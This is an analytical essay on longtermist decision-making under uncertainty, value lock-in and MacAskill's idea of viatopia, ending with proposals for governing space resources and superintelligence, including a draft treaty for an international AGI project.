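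This reply works only if the delay removes no options and has no large effects of its own, and if we have good reason to trust whoever chooses later. A charity that postpones a grant for a month to read a new study may meet these conditions, but a ten-year halt to AI research almost certainly wouldn't, because it would change which countries and companies led the field. So the reply does seem to refute the claim that nobody can ever justify preferring one action to another, but it supports only small delays where the later decision-makers can be trusted.

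Unawareness doesn't support settling the large questions now, either, because people know just as little about what a permanent constitution would lead to. One proposal is to set aside the effects people are clueless about and act on the rest. This would often favour people alive today, whose needs are easier to predict. But the answer can depend on how people group the effects before setting some aside, and nobody has found a grouping that is clearly right.

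### Rules that do without probabilities

Many people dislike bets with unknown odds. Offered an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls, and another with an unknown mixture, they often prefer to bet on the first urn, whichever colour they have to back. This ambiguity aversion might seem to favour caution, but Greaves and MacAskill argue that it depends on what people already stand to lose. Someone who will receive $100 if a red ball comes out of the unknown urn can guarantee the $100 by adding a bet on black from the same urn. Similarly, if the world already faces an unknown risk of catastrophe, a bold policy may make its prospects less ambiguous. (They also think that ambiguity aversion is irrational.)

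Minimax regret is more promising for people who want flexibility. Regret here is the gap between what a policy achieves in some scenario and what the best available policy would have achieved in it. The rule is to choose the policy whose largest regret is smallest. Suppose a government has three policies for mining in space, and mining may prove harmless or harmful:

| Policy | Worth if harmless | Worth if harmful | Largest regret |
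|---|---|---|---|
| License mining now | 100 | −80 | 80 |
| Ten-year moratorium | 70 | −10 | 30 |
| Permanent ban | 0 | 0 | 100 |

Minimax regret, which doesn't require an estimate of how likely harm is, favours the moratorium because its outcome is never far from that of the best option. Many people probably have this in mind when they say that uncertainty favours flexibility. Maximin, which compares only worst cases, favours the ban.

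But the result depends on which scenarios are in the table. Suppose we add one in which a rival ignores all restrictions, where licensing is worth 20 and the other two policies −100. The largest regret rises to 120 for the moratorium but stays at 80 for licensing, so licensing wins. It would win even if the rival were very unlikely to ignore the restrictions, because the rule doesn't use probabilities.

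The result also depends on which policies are compared. A policy of subsidising mining could be added to the two original scenarios, worth 160 if mining is harmless and −200 if it is harmful. Its largest regret is 200, so nobody using the rule would choose it. But it raises the best payoff available in the harmless scenario, which increases the moratorium's largest regret from 30 to 90, while licensing's stays at 80. The rule then favours licensing over the moratorium, so a lobbyist could defeat the moratorium just by getting a reckless proposal onto the agenda.

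Robust decision making, a method RAND Corporation researchers developed for long-term planning, puts less weight on a single extreme case. Analysts test each policy in many simulated futures, find the conditions in which it fails, redesign it and test it again. They look for a policy that does acceptably well in most of the futures they can model, even if it is not the best in any of them.

The redesign is the most useful step here. In the example, the moratorium fails because it still binds the government after a rival has started mining. If it lapsed automatically in that case, and was then worth 10 while licensing was worth 20, its largest regret would fall back to 30 (leaving subsidies aside) and it would again be the best policy. So the method can show how to make a flexible policy less fragile, which matters more for real policies than whether flexibility is good in general.

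It still requires considerable judgement. Someone has to build a model that includes the important futures, and no simulation will include an outcome that nobody has imagined. Someone also has to decide which results are acceptable. If a policy must score at least 0 to pass, licensing and the ban each pass in two of the three mining scenarios, and the original moratorium passes in one. If the minimum is −20, all three policies pass in two scenarios. Analysts who count the simulated futures in which a policy passes are treating those futures as equally important, which is much like giving them equal probabilities.

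### Ranking two real policies

A few comparisons require very little judgement. If one policy leaves open everything that another does, plus something worth having that nobody is likely to misuse, it is better. The Antarctic mining ban almost meets this test, because later generations can still lift it, whereas they couldn't restore a landscape that miners had destroyed. But the ban did close off the option of mining in the 1990s and spending the money then. Most people would call this a small loss compared with a damaged continent, and they are probably right, but they are judging how much each option is worth.

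Most policies give options to some people and take them from others. If a company publishes the files needed to run its AI model, thousands of programmers can adapt it in ways the company would never have tried, but the company can no longer withdraw it. If the company keeps the files secret, it can still publish them later, but in the meantime the programmers can't adapt the model. The principle of keeping options open can't settle which policy is better, because supporters of either can appeal to it. MacAskill's viatopia is partly an attempt to say which options a society should care about.

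People can still compare some sets of options, or menus, without a complete theory of value. The economist James Foster proposed ranking one menu at least as high as another if its best option is at least as good according to every reasonable set of preferences. Suppose one policy would leave a choice between an untouched solar system and one that everybody shares, while another would leave a choice between the shared system and a thousand different private empires. Counting options favours the second policy by 1,001 to 2. If all reasonable people prefer either an untouched or a shared system to any empire, Foster's test favours the first policy without using probabilities. But if even one reasonable person would most prefer an empire, the test gives no ranking, so people who want an answer have to decide whose values count as reasonable.

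## Preventing lock-in by locking something in, 2022 to 2026

Keeping an option open requires protecting it from people who would rather close it, and a protection they can easily remove is of little use. William MacAskill faced this problem in 2022, when he made keeping options open a central aim of longtermism. In his later work, he treats this as only one of several conditions for reaching a good future.

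### Keeping the glass soft

In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill illustrates his comparison of history to molten glass with an example from China. More than two thousand years ago, while the Hundred Schools of Thought competed, Chinese philosophy could have taken many shapes. By the Song dynasty, over a thousand years later, it had set and was much harder to change. MacAskill thinks the whole world is now in a period like that of the Hundred Schools, and that advanced AI could end it by letting some group's ideas persist for millions of years.

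In *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*, Eric Schliesser (2022) complains that MacAskill's book offers no measure of how malleable society is. The book also describes a single global culture, which suggests that society may already be hard to change. Schliesser points out that the age of the Hundred Schools was also the Warring States period, when China had no single empire. The absence of an empire is good for variety, so anyone who wants variety should study the institutions that prevent empires, which he thinks MacAskill neglects. MacAskill can do without a measure of malleability, because his argument requires only that values could become much harder to change than they are now. But if they are already fairly hard to change, protecting today's options won't be enough, and people will also have to reopen some that have closed.

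MacAskill wants a "morally exploratory world", in which societies try out different values and learn from the results. Reason's *What We Owe the Future Is Liberalism* says he thinks this would involve free speech, fairly free migration, a variety of political systems and perhaps charter cities, which are new cities with their own laws. People could leave societies they disliked, and better ideas would spread by persuasion.

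Such a world might not stay varied for long. A culture can also spread without having better values, because its members have more children, attract more immigrants or win more wars. MacAskill therefore considers international rules to stop any country from becoming too populous, much as competition law stops one company from taking over a market. He calls the general problem the lock-in paradox: people need to lock in some institutions and ideas to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values.

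Locking in some rules is consistent with keeping options open. A constitution that forbids the government to cancel elections, for example, takes one option from today's voters but preserves many for later ones. But somebody has to choose the protected rules, and they won't suit everyone. A religious community that regards its morality as settled could live in MacAskill's world, but it would have to let its children hear rival views and leave. Schliesser (2023), in *On What We Owe the Future, part 6*, argues that MacAskill wants a plurality of values without taking seriously the people who are closed-minded and intend to stay that way. He adds that MacAskill's movement is acting as humanity's legislator without anyone's consent, and he expects indignation and political resistance.

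MacAskill still has a practical reason to try. If everyone knew that no one could lock in their values, countries would have less reason to race for powerful AI, neglect safety or go to war to stay ahead. But this works only if the strongest states believe it, and they also have the best chance of locking in their own values.

### Who guards the options

Hanson (2022), in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, distinguishes two routes to lock-in that he thinks MacAskill's book mixes up. In the first, an immortal power with stable values takes over the world and forbids everything else. In the second, nobody takes over, but long competition in a stable environment makes the fittest values the most common. Hanson finds the first unlikely. Firms, cities and nations can last indefinitely, yet their values change, and old software deteriorates even though people can copy it perfectly. Immortal beings might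 also just keep competing with one another.

MacAskill's proposed rules deal with the second route by having a central power limit competition between cultures. Hanson objects that a power strong enough to do this could take the first route itself, a danger he says MacAskill doesn't consider. He guesses that values would converge much faster under central regulators than under free competition. The objection is hard to dismiss if the regulator is permanent. If it has a 1% chance per decade of falling to people who want to keep power for themselves, the chance of this happening is about 10% over a century and 63% over a thousand years. Free competition avoids that danger, but it doesn't protect values that lose, such as those of Bostrom's hobbyists.

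The guardian might be whoever first controls very powerful AI. In *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future*, Soares (2022) would prefer a competent worldwide collaboration but doesn't expect one. He thinks a small group will probably have to stop others from destroying the world with the technology. He argues that this group should not then impose its own values, or even those that most people hold today, and asks readers to imagine that the Romans had made their morals permanent. The group should end the immediate danger before making any lasting decisions, then pass the question of what to do with the universe to a process that leaves room for moral growth.

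Soares is fairly confident that the group would behave well, because he thinks people sane and competent enough to save the world also tend to see this moral hazard. That may be true of researchers, but whoever owns the computers or commands the army could overrule them. MacAskill is less trusting. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, recorded in February 2026, he cites Stalin, Hitler and Mao as examples of the people who end up with total power. He also thinks such people are less likely to reflect on their values, because reflection tends to come from dealing with others. Once the group had disarmed every rival, nobody could make it hand over the decision.

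Whether a small group has to act depends partly on how much time there is. In the comments on the essay, one of its defenders expected AI to go from first matching top scientists to surpassing all of them in one to five years. Another commenter replied that states have negotiated arms agreements within that time. They signed the ban on biological weapons four years after Britain proposed it in 1968, and agreed New START, a nuclear treaty, in about two years.

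A third commenter objected that people who are free to shape the future are also free to torture. This commenter would most dread being offered a button that ended all suffering but fixed their own idea of a good life for ever. Even a group that followed Soares's advice would probably want to rule out a few futures before handing over the rest, and so would face the lock-in paradox again.

### How a decision could outlast its makers

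Hanson bases his doubts about stable values on how people and institutions have behaved so far. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill answers that new technology could remove the main forces that have kept history changing.

| What has kept history moving | What could stop it |
|---|---|
| Rulers die | Digital minds, or much longer lives |
| Children disagree with their parents | Successors whose makers choose their preferences |
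| People change their minds | Precise control over one's own beliefs and desires |
| Institutions drift from their founders' aims | AI that enforces a fixed constitution |
| Rivals compete and conquer | One dominant power, or territory that is very easy to defend |
| Inventions upset the existing order | Better forecasting, and few discoveries left to make |

Several of these could work together. MacAskill imagines Stalin in the 1950s training an AI to imitate him closely and putting copies of it in the Politburo, the police and the army. Without outside interference, the regime could have lasted indefinitely. This kind of permanence doesn't require a single ruler. Two countries could make all their military and police AI enforce the same treaty, provided that each could understand the other's systems well enough to check that they would enforce it.

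If governments can choose the preferences of the minds they create, they won't need to watch their citizens, because the citizens will never want to rebel. The same technology could stop moral change even without a dictator. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science usually advances because older scientists die and newer generations have better views. If parents and companies gave every new mind the morals of the day, new generations might no longer bring moral progress, and the people responsible might think they were only raising their children well.

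If star systems are far easier to defend than to attack, the first division of the stars could last indefinitely. A rule of "finders keepers" would favour whoever was strongest when settlement began, and an auction would favour whoever was richest. Settlement could begin soon after an intelligence explosion. MacAskill thinks minutes or hours of the Sun's energy output would be enough to send small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way, and to other galaxies, at close to the speed of light.

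Rulers have often tried to entrench themselves, so the motive for lock-in needs little proof. The means of achieving it are much less certain. Nobody knows whether star systems would be easy to defend, or whether an AI could faithfully apply a constitution for a million years to cases its drafters never imagined. Hanson adds that even a power that dominated Earth's civilisation would have to compete with aliens in roughly a billion years. That would rule out strict permanence, but a billion years of bad government would still be a catastrophe.

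### A third of the variance

MacAskill estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century. Variance, the average squared distance from the mean, measures how widely the possible values are spread. If the future will be worth either 0 or 100, with equal probability, the variance is 2,500. For it to fall by a third, the century's events would have to move the chance of the good outcome from 50% to about 79% or 21%.

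That would be an enormous change for one century, but two-thirds of the variance would remain, so even on MacAskill's view, most of what determines the future's value will probably still be unsettled in 2100. He expects most of the reduction to come from something other than human extinction or AI disempowering humanity. The figure is his judgement rather than the result of a model. It also doesn't measure how much anyone can influence, because events can settle a great deal that nobody is able to steer.

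A permanent arrangement may begin as a temporary one. MacAskill imagines a new world government whose leaders will very probably stay in power for 10 years. They use that time to make it very likely that they can stay for another 20, and then use those 20 years to secure another 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". The point of no return can therefore come well before anyone has the technology to entrench an arrangement for ever.

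The conclusion depends largely on the doubling. Suppose a regime has a 10% chance of falling during each stage. If every stage lasts 10 years, the regime has about a 35% chance of surviving a century and practically no chance of surviving 10,000 years. If each stage is twice as long as the one before, ten stages cover 10,230 years, and the regime still has a 35% chance of surviving them all. Its chance of lasting 1.3 million years is about 17%. The regime can last this long without being invulnerable, but its yearly risk of falling has to halve at every stage. Few past regimes can have managed that for long, which is why the argument depends heavily on the technologies in the table.

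MacAskill (2025), in *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, suggests using a similar process to gain time for reflection. The country leading in AI could pause its most advanced development for a month, which it could plausibly do without losing its lead. By the end of the month its leaders might see that they needed another, and later several more. Each time they would know more than they do now and have better AI advice. (He applies the same idea to a temporary world constitution.)

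Jacob Watts, commenting on that essay, points out that the two processes aren't alike. Rulers who want power at the first stage still want it at the next, but people who pause to think may not want to think for longer. Watts adds that a series of agreements, for a month, then a year and so on, could itself be a gradual slide into lock-in. Another commenter, OscarD, warns that people who favour rapid progress will see a one-month pause as the first step towards an indefinite one. They would have some reason to, since MacAskill presents the possibility of extending the pause as an advantage.

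### Catastrophe is not the only permanent mistake

If a government can make itself permanent and still leave a fairly good world, preventing existential catastrophe isn't the only way to affect the far future. In Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi use this point against Maxipok, Bostrom's rule of maximising the chance of avoiding such a catastrophe. They divide the gain from any action into two parts. Let *P* be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe if somebody takes the action, and *K* the expected value of the future if humanity does avoid it. *P*<sub>0</sub> and *K*<sub>0</sub> are the same quantities if nobody acts. Counting a catastrophe as worth nothing,

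gain = (*P* − *P*<sub>0</sub>) × *K*<sub>0</sub> + *P* × (*K* − *K*<sub>0</sub>)

The first term is the gain from making catastrophe less likely, and the second is the gain from making the surviving future better. People who follow Maxipok count only the first. In the earlier example of a strong world government, the first term is +0.01*V* and the second is −0.05*V*, for a net loss of 0.04*V*.

Ignoring the second term would do little harm if every future were either nearly worthless or nearly ideal, and nobody could change that. MacAskill and Assadi call this assumption Dichotomy. One argument for it is that any decent society will eventually work out how to become nearly ideal. MacAskill and Assadi reply that people may learn what is good and not care, or may have mistaken ideals and spend their wealth on, for example, temples to a favourite god.

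Another argument is that value has a fairly low upper limit, so most surviving societies will come close to it. A peaceful world of a hundred billion very happy people seems about as good as a world could be. But MacAskill and Assadi doubt that badness has a matching limit, because a hell with ten times as many victims seems many times worse. Some futures could then range from slightly bad to unimaginably bad, and people could do a lot of good by making the worst ones less terrible.

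Perhaps, though, the best use of matter and energy is more than a thousand times better than ordinary uses, so that only futures devoted to it have much value. MacAskill and Assadi are agnostic about this, but they point out that several groups might divide up space. If some groups used their share in the best way and others didn't, the total value could fall anywhere between almost nothing and the maximum. People could then improve the future by slightly increasing the share that goes to groups with better values, even if they prevented no catastrophe.

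Defenders of Maxipok can reply that it already covers the most serious lock-ins. MacAskill and Assadi agree that an inescapable global totalitarian regime would count as an existential catastrophe, even if nobody died. If nearly every permanent mistake destroyed nine-tenths of the future's value, a rule that considered only drastic losses would miss very little. Bostrom also said that the concept of existential risk is most useful when the likely scenarios are either very good or very bad.

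The dispute therefore depends largely on how common moderate lock-ins are. Suppose one of them would reduce the future's value by 5%. Making it 2 percentage points less likely would raise the future's expected value by 0.1%, about as much as cutting extinction risk by 0.1 percentage points. MacAskill and Assadi want longtermists to consider every issue on which decisions could change expected value by at least that much, including the rights of digital minds and the division of space. Nobody has reliable probabilities for such events, but a rough guess is easier to defend than assuming the probability is zero.

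The proposed replacement for Maxipok is to avoid bad lock-ins and improve any that do occur, but in practice this is harder for governments to agree on. Governments that disagree about the best future can still agree not to destroy the world, but they can't agree to improve a lock-in without some shared idea of what would be better.

### Viatopia

MacAskill (2026), in *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, also tries to describe what would be better without saying what the ideal future is. He defines viatopia as a stage from which society is heading for a future close to the best possible, even if nobody yet knows what that future is. He compares humanity to adventurers lost in the wilderness, who may not know where they should end up but know they would see more from higher ground. The long reflection would be one kind of viatopia, although he now thinks superintelligent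 help could make it fairly short.

Under the full definition, a society is a viatopia if its expected value is at least 50% of the value of a guaranteed best feasible outcome. The best feasible outcome is one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, as a highly intelligent and well-informed observer would judge it today. An outcome means the whole history of a society, so people who think that a seizure of power spoils whatever good the new ruler does can count it against the outcome.

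By this definition, open options matter only if they lead to good outcomes. If the best feasible outcome is worth 100, a society with a 60% chance of reaching 90 and a 40% chance of reaching 0 has an expected value of 54 and qualifies. So does a society that is certain to reach 55 but has closed off every other future. A society that could still reach any outcome but has an expected value of 30 doesn't qualify.

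A society with an 80% chance of a value of 100 and a 20% chance of −100 would also qualify, with an expected value of 60, and many people would find that alarming. MacAskill has an alternative definition for those who doubt that value can be measured on such a scale. It requires a very high chance of a near-best outcome and a very low chance of an astronomically bad one, which would exclude this society.

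He also gives two provisional lists of what a viatopia might need. The first adapts an idea from the philosopher John Rawls, who described "primary goods" that rational people want whatever else they want. The equivalents for a whole society might be:

- material abundance;
- scientific knowledge and technological capability;
- the ability to coordinate and so avoid war and other destructive competition;
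- the ability to gain from trade;
- a very low risk of catastrophe.

The second list is about how a society steers itself:

- a wide variety of futures remain possible;
- people are able and willing to reflect on their values;
- better arguments and ideas win out over time;
- decision-making helps people achieve what they value as fully as possible;
- nobody can easily overturn these arrangements.

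Keeping options open is now one of ten conditions, and the last condition on the second list limits it. In the interview with Wiblin, MacAskill compares his approach with the American Constitutional Convention. He thinks the Convention locked in a way of deliberating that allowed experiments, while leaving the outcome open.

MacAskill contrasts viatopia with utopianism and with what Karl Popper called piecemeal engineering. Utopians decide what the ideal society is and aim straight for it, but later generations have usually found their ideals repellent. Piecemeal engineers solve the most urgent problems one at a time, without a grand destination. MacAskill sees a lot to like in this, but he thinks it will be inadequate when many huge problems arrive at once, because people will need a way to rank them. For example, they will have to decide whether to speed up AI to cure diseases and create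 abundance, or slow it down to gain wisdom, security and the ability to coordinate.

### Is viatopia any easier to describe than utopia?

In a comment on the essay, David Mathers asked why people who are so bad at describing utopia should be any better at describing viatopia. Intermediate goals can be easier to identify. Parents can know a child should learn to read without knowing what the child will do for a living. But people get intermediate goals wrong too. The medieval longtermists whom Greaves and MacAskill imagined might well have put the true faith first. And most of MacAskill's primary goods help a society do whatever it wants, so wealth, technology and coordination would make a cruel regime more dangerous.

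The best answer to Mathers is that a society that keeps reflecting and still has other options can correct mistakes in the list, while one that has already built its utopia may not be able to. This answer is weakest on the last condition, because arrangements that nobody can easily overturn may include some of the mistakes.

Mathers also noticed that the essay doesn't mention the concentration of power or wealth. MacAskill addressed this in the February interview, where he treated the distribution of power as one of the main questions about viatopia. He thinks any single actor would probably have the wrong morality, even after reflecting on it.

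Wei Dai's objection is harder to answer. People disagree strongly about which arguments are better, so they will also disagree about whether the better ones are winning. Wei Dai thinks that most people lack the ability or the philosophical tradition to reflect well on their values, and that AI will probably make this worse or not help enough. People also adopt moral views partly to gain status, and they can hardly discuss this motive without losing status. Wei Dai therefore expects viatopia to need a breakthrough in metaphilosophy, the study of how philosophy should work, that is so convincing that everyone accepts it.

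People sometimes accept a procedure while disagreeing about its results, as they do with courts. But a court can do much of its job by ending a dispute, whereas viatopia is supposed to lead towards values that are actually good. MacAskill's morally exploratory world suggests another solution, in which individuals would choose between societies and the best societies would win out over time. Yet people may move for higher wages, and MacAskill himself says that faster growth doesn't make a society morally superior. Those a society treats worst may also be unable to leave it, as is true of farm animals.

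A reader called Simon asked when viatopians and piecemeal problem-solvers would act differently, since both want abundance, safety and trade. A piecemeal engineer, for example, might accept the strong world government because it solves the most urgent problem, bioterrorism, and might ignore the division of the stars because it isn't urgent yet. A viatopian would have reason to oppose the government and to start working on how to divide the stars. But someone in Popper's tradition could treat lock-in as another urgent problem, and the two approaches would then differ mainly in how far ahead they look.

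MacAskill's lists also don't settle whether to speed up or slow down AI, the question he uses against piecemeal engineering. Abundance and technological capability are reasons to speed it up, while low risk, coordination and reflection are reasons to slow it down, and he doesn't say how to weigh them. The 50% definition could settle the question in principle, but only if someone could estimate how close each policy would bring humanity to one of the best futures in 10,000. MacAskill says he will discuss in later essays what viatopia might concretely look like. Until he does, the concept gives governments little help with the decisions they face now.

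Simon himself suggested relying on markets, with several competing superintelligences and taxes on the harm they cause to others. Toby Ord replied that even perfect markets guarantee only that nobody can gain without someone else losing, which could still leave billions of people poor. To reach the best outcome, a government might first have to redistribute wealth on a huge scale. Simon agreed that redistribution was important to the plan. Somebody would still have to decide how much to redistribute and to whom, preferably before the superintelligences' owners became rich enough to refuse.

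## Drafting rules for space and superintelligence now, 2025 and 2026

Whoever owns a superintelligence or a large off-world industry may be able to refuse any rule they dislike, so governments have a reason to write the rules before then. Since 2025, MacAskill and his colleagues at Forethought have proposed clauses, triggers and voting shares for such rules. These proposals are a good test of the charge that longtermism avoids present decisions, because anyone drafting a rule has to specify who must do what, and when.

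### What governments are already settling

In October 2026, Vietnam became the 78th country to sign the Artemis Accords, according to NASA. The Accords allow "safety zones" around lunar operations so that missions don't interfere with one another. Hindustan Times reports that these zones aren't meant to establish ownership, and that signatories should notify one another and coordinate where necessary. But a country can't have a zone until it has an operation on the Moon, so the first countries to arrive will probably decide in practice how large a zone can be.

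Many countries also have their own laws on what their agencies and companies may do in space. Antena 3 reports that space lawyers increasingly accept that states can own what they extract from the Moon, even though they can't own the Moon itself. Hussein Badreddine, who teaches space law at the University of Sydney, says that if nations can exploit the deep sea, they can exploit space too. The comparison is incomplete, because the Moon has no equivalent of the International Seabed Authority.

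The United States plans to finish a lunar base costing roughly $20 billion by 2032, with about 25 launches by 2029, according to International Business Times. China plans its own lunar research station in the 2030s, according to the American Institute of Physics. Zakon.kz's *Названы несколько стран, которым на самом деле принадлежит Луна* reports that NASA has sped up its plan for a lunar reactor on the grounds that China and Russia might otherwise build one first and declare an exclusion zone. The same article quotes researchers who think that if only China and the United States operate on the Moon, they could agree on the rules between themselves. Critics of the Artemis Accords say they favour American mining interests and bypass the United Nations.

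The UN talks on space resources are moving more slowly. Ünüvar writes that the first of the planned meetings took place on 24 September 2026. Even non-binding principles could matter as a precedent. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) expected states to make major new agreements on space by about 2027, and noted that the last significant one has lasted nearly 60 years almost unchanged.

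Pultarova (2026), in *Don't turn the moon into the Wild West, scientists warn*, reports that researchers are calling for a moratorium on industrial exploitation of the Moon because they fear that moving too fast could damage it irreversibly. MacAskill would also begin by delaying extraction, though he is worried about who will own the galaxy rather than about the lunar environment and the scientific material in it.

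### A delay, a threshold and a clause

In *How to Make the Future Better*, a 2025 essay for Forethought, MacAskill lists several ways to delay the large-scale use of space. Governments could ban people from owning or using certain resources, or limit how much they own or use. They could also sign non-binding agreements, promote an informal norm, or require many states to approve a claim before anyone makes it. The United States could do some of this alone and set a precedent for others. But MacAskill thinks the world probably won't choose to delay.

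Conditional rules demand less of governments today. A restriction might start only when an intelligence explosion has begun, or when the space economy has grown to 1% of the size of Earth's. If off-world industry then doubled every six months while Earth's economy stood still, it would match Earth's economy in about three years and four months. Governments could spend that time enforcing rules they had already agreed on, but without a prior agreement they might still be negotiating when the time ran out, as they are after a decade of work on the seabed mining code.

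A figure of 1% is less vague than the Moon Agreement's trigger, but only if the parties agree on what to measure. If the space economy includes satellite television and navigation, ordinary business on Earth could trigger the rule before anyone mines anything. If it includes only sales of material from space, a company could stay under the limit by using everything it mined in its own factories. An intelligence explosion would be even harder to define.

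MacAskill's third suggestion is a clause for any new space law or treaty. It would make travel beyond the solar system, or claims to resources there, conditional on international agreement. Alternatively, it could allow such travel only after inspectors had verified that its purpose was scientific. He thinks this clause could pass without much pushback, presumably because hardly anyone expects to send such a mission soon.

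That is also the clause's main weakness. Governments may sign it readily because they don't expect ever to have to obey it, then abandon it once obeying it becomes a burden. It would also have to stop probes before launch, since nobody could recall one afterwards. MacAskill and Moorhouse think a probe weighing a kilogram or less might be enough to found a civilisation, so inspectors could easily miss the probe, but the energy needed to launch it would be harder to hide. Accelerating one kilogram to 99% of the speed of light takes at least as much energy as the world's power stations now generate in nearly two days. A probe travelling at a tenth of the speed of light would need more than a thousand times less, so enforcing the clause by monitoring energy use would be much better at stopping fast probes than slow ones.

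If delay fails, states will have to decide who gets what. MacAskill asks whether everyone should get an equal share, what future generations and digital people should get, how many star systems to leave as nature reserves, and whether owners may create beings that suffer terribly. He says he has no good answers, and he thinks the default may well be "seizers keepers". He expects widespread settlement to begin only a few years after politicians realise it is coming, so he wants at least some public discussion beforehand. That seems a modest request, and it doesn't require anyone to settle the answers in advance.

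### Would better-informed successors write better treaties?

A sceptic could say that this drafting is premature. If superintelligence turns out to be uncontrollable, treaties about asteroids won't matter. If people can control it, they can ask it to write much better treaties than today's diplomats could. Either way, the only thing worth working on now is keeping AI under control.

MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that people should leave some problems to later AI systems. For example, if AI will soon make drug discovery much faster, there is little point in expanding the manual search for new drugs now. But they argue that other problems will arrive before AI can help solve them. A small group might use moderately advanced AI to seize control of a country or an AI company. Even if a later superintelligence could work out how to restore the balance of power, that group would control it.

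Some preparations also take years, however clever the advisers are, because governments need time to negotiate treaties and set up institutions. Politicians and chief executives often stay in their posts for years, so the people in charge when superintelligence arrives may have been chosen by voters and boards well before then. States are setting norms for autonomous weapons now, and those precedents may affect how many drones they build later. A bargain to share power is also easiest to reach while nobody knows who will win.

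These are good reasons to prepare early, but they don't justify settling everything early. On the political rights of digital minds, for example, MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that a rule of one vote per AI would give most of the power to whichever AI copied itself fastest. A government that adopted this rule in 2026 in an effort to be fair could make a disastrous mistake that its successors would easily have avoided. The seabed negotiators of 1982 made a much smaller mistake of the same kind when they tied mining to forecasts of nickel consumption.

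The reply works best for rules that keep the later decision open. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest an agreement not to send settlement probes beyond the solar system, at least temporarily or without widespread approval, so that people can use superintelligence to work out how to govern settlement before it starts. This would leave the rules to better-informed drafters, as the sceptic wants, and prevent early settlement from deciding the matter before they can. A ban on seizing power is similar, because it leaves most questions of policy to whoever wins later elections. Dividing the galaxies now would be different, since we know little about what our successors will want them for.

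Work done today could also make AI advice available sooner. Governments often adopt new software slowly because of procurement rules and worries about data. If they had secure AI advisers ready before a crisis, their negotiators wouldn't have to choose between acting in ignorance and waiting for advice.

### A convention called by a panel of experts

One proposal tries to schedule the drafting for the moment when it would be most useful. MacAskill (2026), in *Idea*, a note from February 2026, calls for an "intelligence explosion convention". It would work as follows:

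1. Well in advance, governments define a threshold that marks the start of an intelligence explosion, using technical tests of AI, investment figures and economic data as guidelines.
2. A panel of leading experts decides when AI has crossed the threshold.
3. The United States, which has committed itself beforehand, pauses its most advanced AI development for one month.
4. Other countries can send delegates if they verifiably pause as well and refrain from aggression, such as stealing AI models.
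5. The delegates draft treaties on further AI development, new weapons, resources on Earth and in space, the protection of democracy, incomes once human labour is obsolete, and the rights of digital minds.
6. If a month isn't long enough, they extend the convention.

The threshold has to fall within a fairly narrow period. It should come before AI poses a serious risk of taking over, and while other countries can still pressure the leader, for example by withholding essential equipment, but late enough for politicians to see what is happening and for AI to give useful advice. As with Collingridge's dilemma, nothing guarantees that such a period exists. MacAskill thinks it does if the explosion takes several months or a few years, which is his best guess. If it took only days, the delegates would arrive too late.

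A panel can also get the date wrong. One reader of the proposal worries that the panel might declare an explosion because AI had passed some test, even though progress wasn't exploding. The reader also fears that governments might wait for an event that never comes and neglect the dangers that build up in the meantime. Others object to conditional commitments in general, because by the time anyone verifies that the condition holds, a dangerous system may already have escaped. An early threshold reduces that danger but makes false alarms more likely.

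One month is very short for diplomacy. States negotiating on a single subject, with no emergency, took three years to replace the Antarctic mining convention with a ban. MacAskill replies that people usually draft most of a constitution well before the convention meets, and that scheduling a convention would give think tanks and governments a reason to start. That is plausible, but the plan then depends on somebody writing detailed drafts now. Without them, the convention would probably produce a declaration of principles or adopt whatever text the strongest delegation had brought.

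That delegation would probably be American. MacAskill expects the United States to have the final say, and compares the convention to the founding of the United Nations, whose charter the Americans largely wrote. He thinks the United States might agree to a pause because it would make theft of its models or a pre-emptive attack less likely, and because political leaders dislike upheavals that could remove them from power. It is uncertain whether the country would obey the treaties afterwards. MacAskill says it might choose to, or the treaties might require it to develop any further AI with other countries.

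In an essay from October 2025, MacAskill described a more ambitious version. Once people have built AI that is as capable as humans and does what they intend, the leading country invites representatives of every country to spend a month writing a constitution for the world. They decide who gets space resources and what rights AIs have. If they aren't ready to settle these questions, they can adopt a constitution that lasts only a year, then negotiate again, and repeat this until they are ready, whether that takes months or thousands of years.

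Jacob Watts's worry about a gradual slide into lock-in applies here. If the first constitution lasted a month and each later one lasted twice as long as the one before, the eleventh would last 85 years, and most of the delegates who adopted it wouldn't live to see it expire. Delegates might have good reasons for each extension, since people can't plan their lives around a constitution that changes every month. But an official who likes the current provisions can make the same argument, and each longer term gives that official more time to prepare for the next vote.

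One remedy would be to cap the length of every term and require more support for longer terms. Delegates could still renew the same text forever, but they would have to defend it regularly to people who could reject it.

### A draft treaty for building AGI together

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) goes further and includes a draft treaty, which MacAskill offers as work in progress. The draft defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than human experts. Under the treaty, several governments would build AGI together in a project modeled on Intelsat, and the project would later build superintelligence.

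The nine founding members would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The first five already share intelligence, and the other four are important to the supply of advanced chips. Other countries, including China, could join later. MacAskill leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make China more likely to join, although Taiwan could invest under the name Chinese Taipei. He admits that the group is unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population, but thinks that otherwise one country may decide everything.

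Members could train an AI model with more than 10<sup>27</sup> calculations only if the project approved and could check that the model wouldn't be able to automate much AI research. Non-members that accepted the same limit and didn't attack members would get a share of the profits, access to some of the project's models, and a promise that nobody would use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that refused would lose all trade related to AI.

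The United States would own 52% of the project and the other eight founders 15% between them. Countries in good standing would get 10%, and later investors could buy the remaining 23%. Votes would depend on ownership, so the United States could decide ordinary questions alone. Major decisions, such as when to release a model or which values it should have, would need two-thirds of the votes. The United States could block any of these, since everyone else would own only 48%.

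The United States might also be able to pass major decisions alone. Companies can buy shares but get no votes. If they bought the whole 23% and only voting shares counted, the United States would hold 52 of the 77 votes, just over two-thirds. MacAskill's summary guards against this by requiring two-thirds of the founding members to agree to a major decision as well, but the draft treaty at the end of the note omits this condition. Real negotiators would surely notice the mistake, but it shows how easily a technical detail about shares could determine who controls superintelligence.

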